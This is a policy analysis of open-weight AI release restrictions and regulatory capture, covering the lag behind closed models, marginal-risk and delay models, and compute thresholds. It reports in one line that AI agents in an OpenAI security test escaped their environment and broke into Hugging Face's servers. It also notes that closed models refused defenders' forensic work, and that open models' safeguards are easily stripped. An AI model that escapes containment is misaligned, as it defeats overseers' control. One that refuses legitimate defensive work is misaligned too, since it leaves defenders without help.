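# Designing open-weight release restrictions that resist capture by incumbent developers

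## Open weights, the lag behind closed models, and regulatory capture

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers (often billions or trillions of them) that training produced and that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. A release restriction is any rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing weights. Supporters want to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of general circulation, or at least slow their spread. Opponents argue that restrictions would shield the leading firms from their cheapest competitors. Such rules are hard to draft because the same rule can have both effects.

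### What publishing the weights allows

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), uses "fully open-source" only for models whose makers release the code and training data along with the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, usually under a licence, but keeps back some or all of the training recipe, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the American dispute of 2026, is an open-weight release. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, put about 1.56 terabytes of files on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The licence lets people download the model, host it themselves and adapt it, though high-revenue companies that resell access need a separate agreement.

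Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see their queries or cut off their access. This privacy benefits both law firms with confidential work and attackers. Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face staff used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack, because the leading American closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the forensic data.

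Holders can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples they choose. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that they can adapt it to almost any application. Fine-tuning starts from capabilities that someone else has already paid to create. For example, the coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2 on an earlier Moonshot release, Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

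Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A model's trained refusal to write malicious code, for example, is encoded in its weights, and further training can remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimated that stripping a leading Chinese model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Many users need not pay even that, because by early December 2026 anyone could download a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with its guardrails already removed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Security researchers also use such versions to find and study vulnerabilities.

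Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) states in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can patch its model, suspend a customer or withdraw the service. A developer that has published weights can delete its own download page, but existing copies keep working. People rename copies, build them into other products and pass them on without disclosing where they came from, which is why the two House committees thought such models harder to trace than the Huawei radio equipment that Congress once paid to remove from American networks.

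If a regulator allows the release of an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, no later order can recall it, whereas a harmless model that was held back can still be published later. But delay can also do lasting harm, because the developer may never recover the market opportunity it lost, and its rivals keep whatever they gained in the meantime.

### The lag, and why some people see it as time

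The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Estimates depend on how the lag is measured. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay against restrictions, Stout (2026) takes Kimi K3 as a sign that the lag is now quarters rather than years.

The argument is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. If it is first released as a closed model, its developer can limit who uses it, watch for abuse, and give early access to the maintainers of important software so they can find and fix their flaws. When an open-weight model with the same ability arrives some months later, attackers can use it without being monitored, but the flaws that are easiest to exploit will already have been fixed. A release restriction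 is meant to lengthen the lag by law.

As an example, the House committees wrote that in September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American closed model deemed too dangerous for general release five months before. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The lag in this example was still nearly six months, so their claim depends on whether such a lag is safe. It is much less safe when the trailing model writes working exploits than when it writes mediocre code. The comparison also came from a firm that competes with Zhipu. The committees had firmer support from a government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which identified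 Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then.

A longer lag between closed and open-weight models protects people only if someone patches vulnerabilities in the meantime. Stout makes the same point about export controls on hardware, which he thinks gain time at best. An American rule would also lengthen the lag only if it bound the developers likely to close the gap, and in 2026 the leading open-weight models came from China.

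### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means steering a rule, or the body that applies it, towards a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. Discussions of it usually start from Stigler (1971), in which the economist George Stigler analysed regulation in terms of demand and supply. Industries demand regulation because the state has powers no firm has to pay subsidies, keep out new rivals, fix prices, and burden or favour products that compete with an industry's own. Politicians supply it because small, well-organised groups are good at getting what they want from the political process. In Stigler's account, industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although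 readers now identify the article with the idea.

Small groups do well in lobbying because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and gives the $100 million to three firms. Hardly any customer will attend a hearing over a dollar, while each firm can justify a team of lawyers. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to technology law, arguing that restrictions with concentrated benefits and diffuse costs tilt policy towards incumbents, the developers that already lead the market when lawmakers write the rule. He would rather leave most new technology to general law on fraud, injury and contract.

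A release restriction could help an incumbent in two of the ways on that list. It could keep a newcomer out, if the newcomer wins its first users by giving away weights. It could also suppress a substitute, because a model that a customer can host for the cost of the computing competes directly with a paid service. People in the industry use "moat" for an advantage that lasts because rivals cannot cheaply copy it or get around it. A legal bar on publishing the matching model would be a much better moat than a technical lead that open-weight developers match within months. Stout argues that a ban on open-weight models would give a small group of American firms such a moat.

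Incumbents can benefit from a rule without lobbying for it. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, citing the transfer of government data to China, intelligence collection and security flaws. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, companies whose civilian contracts carry the relevant clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek or anything developed from it, and must report any find within three business days. If the inquiry costs $100,000, a contractor with $1 billion in federal sales spends 0.01% of them on it, while a contractor with $2 million spends 5%. A company that rents a model from one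 large closed developer can probably answer quickly, but a company that built its product from downloaded models has to trace what each one was developed from. The order has moved business towards large suppliers, though every official involved may have been thinking only about data security. Drafters who look for capture only in the motives of the people asking for a rule will therefore miss part of the problem.

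According to a 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, the article is still heavily cited, but its theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins. Some rules plausibly exist because an industry wanted them, but industries have opposed too many new rules for this to be the general explanation. Ernesto Dal Bó surveyed the later literature in *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006). The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* in an attempt to give scholarly footing to what a Brookings reviewer, in *What is regulatory capture?*, called "a rather undisciplined political idea". In their introduction, Carpenter and Moss (2013) set out the critics' familiar charge that firms which capture a regulator can use the state's power to hinder other firms' entry or success.

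In their collection, Moss and Carpenter also describe a second direction, which they call corrosive capture. An industry pushes to shrink a rule or weaken its enforcement. They think this is probably now considerably more common than industry efforts to expand regulation, particularly since the growth of health, safety and environmental rules, which cut across many industries. Carpenter's chapter in the collection examines corrosive capture in the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medicines.

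Companies have a financial interest on both sides of the debate over open weights. Developers of closed models stand to gain if the law removes free competitors. Others stand to gain if the law leaves open models alone, including Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral, which publish weights themselves, and venture funds that back start-ups unable to afford the best closed services. A drafter who guards against capture by only one side can easily end up favoring the other. An example came from the White House in August 2026. Its plan for voluntary government review of advanced models would leave out open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption makes sense as a way to avoid entrenching leading firms, because it spares smaller and cheaper developers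 a burden that those firms carry easily. But it also removes from review the models that nobody can recall. A commentary in Tech Policy Press that month agreed with industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argued that the industry's campaign had "overshot its mark", since it does not follow that open models should escape duties to reduce risk.

If Congress responded to the commentary by giving an agency broad power to hold back any open model it considered dangerous, that would close the gap in review but also give every incumbent a reason to court the agency.

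### How the dispute reached December 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing or releasing AI models.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its full weights on 27 July, and most of the dispute over the model took place between those dates. Independent evaluators placed it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, and shares in American AI companies fell. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique, but Kratsios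 alleged that Moonshot had done it covertly and on an industrial scale. He also accused the company of using export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

A Moonshot executive had denied distillation claims the day before and credited K3's gains to the company's own design. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", and several AI researchers told CNN they doubted that the interval between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion was long enough for distillation on that scale. The public record does not settle the matter. If the charge is true, distillation through Anthropic's own service accounts for part of the shrinking lag. Stout argues that the failure would then lie in how a closed developer guarded access to its service, and that restricting open models would spare incumbents the competitive consequences of their own weak security.

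Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the same day that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American firms need a licence to export certain goods and technology to foreign parties on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department maintains. Also on 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, urged the president not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American providers. A larger industry letter argued similarly two days later, and Anthropic's chief executive replied to that letter on 27 July.

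In the autumn the government acted against particular Chinese firms but left open release alone. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, in an advisory on industrial-scale distillation. That month Congress also advanced legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 October DHS published its DeepSeek order, which had taken effect months earlier. Most accounts date it to 24 July, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June.

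The House report followed on 20 November. The two committees had spent seven months on it, with document requests and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the statement announcing the findings, describes the American problem as a forced choice between expensive American proprietary models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

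The committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main ones, which include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a national programme to produce American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading closed models for training. They see open release as a business in which America is losing and want it to compete. That programme should be examined for capture just as a restriction would be, because barring foreign models from government work and subsidising domestic ones would benefit American developers whether or not it improved security.

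By then Democrats had won control of both chambers of Congress, taking at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 in the elections of 3 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both chairmen behind the House report are Republicans and will lose their chairs when the new Congress sits in January. The fate of their recommendations depends on their successors, who have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports but have not yet agreed on how to organise the work. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

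### What federal law restricts in December 2026

The federal restrictions in force apply to government purchasing and chips. None of the measures described here stops American developers from publishing weights or makes them wait to do so. Private users can still download Chinese models for work unconnected with the government.

The DHS order restricts purchasing by federal civilian agencies, except for their national security systems, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names. Agencies may apply for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Commerce Department already controlled chip exports to China, and on 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around those controls by renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas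 data centres. Such a rule may slow the training of future models, but it does not affect weights already in circulation.

Bessent's threat would not have changed that by much. An Entity List designation limits what Americans may export to the listed company, but it does not stop them from downloading a file the company has given away. Zhipu was already on the list when the House committees described its new model, and the weights were publicly available. Stout adds that freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations, and that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions, exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 measures against TikTok. Stout advocates against bans, and a court might read the exemption more narrowly for a model than for a video app. Until one does, it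 is uncertain whether a president could use existing law to stop a published model from spreading.

Congress could change the law, but the bills closest to passage in early December concern hardware. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave them momentum, and legislators want to attach them to the annual defence bill. They would require makers to track the location of advanced chips, give Congress more say over exports and let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The outcome was still open on 3 December. One advocate of the measures told Marketplace that at least a couple of them had as much as a 65% chance of passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

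A bill on the models themselves is further off. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict. The business group Leadership Now Project has asked for more, including government authority to halt deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk.

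## Working out whether a restriction would buy any safety

A release restriction makes people safer only if it delays someone who would otherwise do harm, and if someone else uses the delay to prepare. Before choosing a threshold or an agency, a drafter should write down the harm, the people the rule should delay, and the defence that others will build in the meantime. For example, the aim might be to keep ransomware gangs from using an open-weight model against hospitals until the hospitals have fixed the flaws it can find. An official could check whether the rule had achieved that. If the aim were only "preventing misuse of advanced AI", nobody could tell afterwards whether a six-month delay had helped.

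Sometimes this exercise is enough to rule out a restriction. A restriction on downloads will hardly delay a foreign intelligence service that can steal weights or train its own model. If the defence is a vaccine factory that takes four years to build, an extra six months to prepare makes little difference.

Software is the case with the most evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit that limited release with helping defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu's comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, followed about five months after Mythos Preview. These researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that limited release works. Finding a flaw is also only the first step, because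 someone then has to write, test and ship a fix, and users have to install it. In October 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A drafter should therefore count a flaw as defended only once users have installed the fix, since publishing it may even help attackers for a while.

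In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a few leading developers first have a capability and when nearly everyone does. She argued that the capability will probably spread anyway, so the buffer is time to prepare.

### Comparing a release with what people can already do

A drafter also needs to know how much more harm people could do with the release than they already can with existing models, search engines and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a test of this marginal risk for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defenders could handle the added risk, and states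 the assumptions.

Suppose a gang using the best existing open-weight model can break into 30 of 100 poorly defended hospitals, and a new model would let it break into 36. The marginal risk of releasing the new model is six hospitals. An official who counts all 36 will overstate what a restriction could prevent, since the gang keeps the old model either way.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was too thin to show how much risk open models added for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In a July 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reasoned in much the same way. It advised against restricting open weights at that time and told the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. That advice predates every model discussed in this section, so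 it is a better guide to how to approach the question than to the answer in December 2026.

The comparison is easy to get wrong in two ways. One is to treat a closed model as a substitute for everybody. It is a substitute only for people who can make it do the harmful thing. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, while the same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded models. (That is a developer's test of its own product.)

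The other mistake builds up over several releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five models in a row each let the gang break into six more hospitals, each increase may look tolerable, yet the gang can now break into 60 in total. A regulator can catch this by also comparing each model with the baseline on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

### Whom a restriction delays

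Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats marginal risk as a matter of timing and works it out separately for each group. There are sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and a scattered population of defenders. A laboratory has already trained a dangerous model and has four options:

- keep it behind a controlled service;
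- give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights at once with default safeguards;
- publish the weights at once with minimal restrictions.

Commey scores each option by its benefits minus its harms over time, giving later years less weight, and subtracts a one-off penalty for irreversible losses.

The most important inputs are how quickly different groups find substitutes for a restricted model. Each group might still build an equivalent, steal one, distil one from a hosted service, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign release. Commey combines these routes into one rate per group, λ, which gives an average wait of 1/λ years. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Other inputs include how useful the model is to each group, how much casual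 misuse a public release would invite, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much the safeguards deter misuse or hinder legitimate work.

The main result is that a restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. That is plausible where adversaries can steal or smuggle and defenders are underfunded and obey the law.

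Commey also calculates which group a release would help most by a given date. If the model has usefulness q to a group, releasing it adds q × e^(−λt) to that group's expected capability t years from now, where e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would not have found a substitute by then. If the model is equally useful to both groups, then at the baseline rates a release adds 0.39q to sophisticated adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to defenders', so withholding the model would deprive defenders of more.

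That doesn't yet favour publishing. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so their λ is close to zero and a release gives them nearly all of q. A release can also add more to adversaries than to defenders when adversaries find substitutes more slowly. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, a release can add more to them if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

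For the head-start option, Commey gives the probability that defenders have protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If μ is the defenders' deployment rate and τ the length of the window in years, the probability is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The baseline μ of 2.5 means that defenders take about five months on average. A six-month window then succeeds about 60% of the time, and a one-month window about 18%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a full year succeeds only 11% of the time, and no window, however long, does better than one in nine. Commey therefore recommends tying a head start to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

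The best of the four options depends heavily on the inputs. In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years comes out best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, release with safeguards came out best 43.6% of the time, a head start 31.3%, controlled access 18.3% and minimally restricted release 6.8%. Narrowing the input ranges cut controlled access's share to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%.

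These percentages describe the combinations Commey chose and don't measure how likely each option is to be right in the real world. All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how long a criminal group takes to find an adequate substitute, or how many people attack only because a tool is free. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is a preprint by a single author. It is most useful as a list of things a reviewer must estimate, and as a warning that whoever picks the ranges can largely determine the answer. Developers of closed models and companies that give weights away each have an obvious reason to want particular ranges.

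### How long the open-weight lag is

The open-weight lag is the best available evidence on how soon a substitute will appear. Most estimates of it measure the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored as well on some test.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The difference was eight index points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at about three months.

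The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

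The longer figure came from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The main one has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It adds that the results do not show whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks also have no active defenders, unlike many real ones. AISI thinks its set-up slightly understated what the open-weight models could do. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

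AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon matched at least part of that jump. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. The gap of about five months that Fasano and colleagues reported covers only the ability to build an exploit from start to finish.

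The newest figures for general ability are in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published the weights of a better model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts from the closed models' public release dates, so the lag behind laboratories' private models may be longer.

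Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a degraded version would make the gap look larger than it is.

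Late in 2026 some people began to say that the gap was widening. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine, because Chinese laboratories now find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and closed developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Both causes are plausible, but the article gives no method for the nine-month figure, which it expects only if distillation curbs slow Chinese developers further. The measurements don't show a clear widening yet. Barry's estimate of six to seven months and AISI's of four to seven come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier at its release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3.

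Extrapolating the lag has a poor record. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and predicted, half in jest, that the lag would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a different index. A rule that will last for years needs a fresh measurement of the lag in the specific dangerous ability each time an official applies it.

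### A six-month hold that gains one month

A hold is a period during which a developer may not publish a particular model's weights. The safety window is the extra time a hold gives for preparing defences, and it can be much shorter than the hold.

In a hypothetical case, a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, and an American developer plans to publish an open-weight model with the same capability five months later. A six-month hold would delay that release to month 11. But a foreign laboratory that the rule does not bind publishes an equal model at month 6, so attackers can download the capability then instead of at month 5. The hold delays the American model by six months but gives defenders only one extra month.

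Only the foreign date changes in the table below.

| Foreign model appears | Attackers get the capability without the hold | Attackers get it with the hold | Safety window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 4 | 0 months |
| Month 6 | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 month |
| Month 8 | Month 5 | Month 8 | 3 months |
| Month 11 or later | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 months |

In general, if d is the planned domestic date, h the length of the hold and f the date of the first equal foreign release, then

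safety window = min(d + h, f) − min(d, f).

The window is the time from the domestic date to the foreign date, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of the length of the hold.

Nobody knows in advance when the foreign model will appear (f), so an official should calculate the window for each plausible date and average the results. If the model is equally likely to appear at month 4, 6, 8 or 14, the windows are 0, 1, 3 and 6 months, and the average is 2.5. Putting the average date, month 8, into the formula gives 3, which is too high because the window is no longer for a release at month 14 than for one at month 11.

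The same formula works for a single group of attackers if f is the earliest date that group gets an equal model by any route. If a state agency steals the closed model's weights at month 3, its window is zero whatever the foreign laboratories do. A gang that relies on free downloads may still face the one-month delay.

The gain also depends on when the defence is ready. In the original example, the hold helps only with patches that users install between month 5 and month 6. Patches installed by month 4 were in time anyway, and those that take until month 9 are too late either way. Software fixes arrive continuously, so the hold may still help with a fair number of them, but it gains nothing if the defence depends on one large project that finishes in month 9.

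When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks. Ergo scored 323 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi scored 337. Judged by general ability, a hold on Ergo of any length would have gained no time. General ability is only a rough guide, because Ergo might be better than Kimi at some particular dangerous task, but an official who wanted to hold it would have to show that.

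A hold could gain more time if an American developer published an open-weight model well ahead of the Chinese ones, or if the curbs on rented chips slowed Chinese laboratories. In the example, a foreign release at month 9 instead of month 6 would lengthen the window from one month to four. The formula assumes that the hold doesn't change the foreign release date. If foreign developers build on American open-weight models, holding those models could delay foreign releases too.

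### The case against restricting at all

Some critics would reject a hold even with a longer window. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an August 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. It says regulators should consider how confident they are in an estimate of harm as well as how likely and how bad the harm would be. It cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found wide disagreement among experts about loss of control and no clear verdict on whether AI would favour cyber attackers or defenders.

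The essay also argues that the developer is not the only safeguard. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. Keeping the best models closed, meanwhile, would leave businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a few firms, unable to inspect or adapt it.

In August 2025, the essay claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer a safe claim about cyberattacks, given the April jump that AISI measured and GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits on its own. But the demand for evidence doesn't depend on that claim, and a regulator can now meet that demand for some capabilities by testing a model.

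Gomes (2026) raises a different objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which is that closing off access moves development and use out of sight. When people cannot get a capable model legally, Gomes expects some of them to turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware or providers outside Western rules, where auditors cannot monitor them. The evidence comes from related problems. By December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

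This shows that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that evasion cancels the benefit. The buyer of a smuggled chip still spends money and time getting it. The prohibited tools in the survey are public AI services that employers had banned, not open-weight models. The objection is stronger for weights than for chips, because a file is much easier to copy and people who would have used an American model can download a Chinese one. Gomes allows that a restriction would push less activity out of sight if the government also offered a legal alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

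Defenders also lose access under a restriction. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in July because the closed ones refused to analyse the attack on it. One critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because an incident-response team with a model on its own servers can respond quickly, but most hospitals have no such team. This is an argument for giving vetted defenders a copy during any hold, which Commey also suggests for critical infrastructure.

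### Acting before the evidence is complete

Supporters of restriction reply that officials can lift an unnecessary hold but cannot undo a dangerous release, and AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible". The AI Frontiers essay concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model once someone discovers what it can do. Supporters therefore argue that if officials wait for conclusive evidence, it will come too late to be useful.

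The argument for restricting releases because they are irreversible is right in principle, but it justifies less than its supporters often want. The irreversible event is the first publication of a capability by anyone. Once an equal foreign model is available for download, withholding the domestic one no longer prevents that event, and the argument loses most of its force. It is strongest for a capability that no open-weight model yet has.

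Delay also causes losses, which officials can compare with the gain in safety. Defenders and ordinary users go without the model while it is held back, and its developer may lose ground to rivals. If the loss from each month of delay is one unit, the six months of delay in the example are justified only if the one month of safety they provide is worth more than six units. If officials think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous in the way they fear, a month's protection from a model that really is dangerous must be worth more than 60 units. Protection from a model that could help someone start a pandemic could easily be worth far more than that, but protection from one that makes phishing emails slightly more convincing almost certainly isn't.

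Commey similarly treats irreversibility as a one-off loss to set against yearly gains. Where a state adversary already holds an equal model, publishing with safeguards is better than controlled access only if the net yearly gain exceeds the discount rate times the extra one-off loss. At the baseline rate of 0.35, a release that risks 10 units of permanent loss has to bring a net gain of more than 3.5 units a year. Commey leaves users to decide how large a catastrophe to assume, and people who disagree about open weights often disagree about that number.

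Incomplete evidence can therefore justify a hold when the feared harm is very large, no equal open-weight model exists, and the extra months would help to finish a defence already under way. An official can check the second and third conditions fairly quickly. One way to do so, which the AI Frontiers essay would accept if necessary, is to require frontier developers by law to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document why they decided to publish.

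## Thresholds based on size, spending or rank

Developers publish far more models than any agency could test, and most are harmless. A release restriction therefore needs a threshold, the measured level at which it begins to apply. The simplest thresholds use the computing that went into a model, its number of parameters (the individual weights), its cost, or its place in a ranking. These measure danger only indirectly, on the assumption that the biggest and best models could do the most harm.

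### Why legislators count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 Biden executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no model on the market had reached at the time. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same threshold into law, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

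Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended training compute as a measure because officials can count it and developers know the figure before release. Developers can also estimate it before training starts. If a developer plans to run 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, training will use about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer therefore knows before spending the money whether it will be free to give the finished model away. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that compute tracks performance more closely than parameter count or training data size does, and is harder for developers to manipulate.

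Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes compute thresholds as a way to pick out models for closer attention, such as testing and incident reporting. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time and money when the threshold only triggers testing, but much more when it determines whether the model may be published.

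### Getting the same capability with less compute

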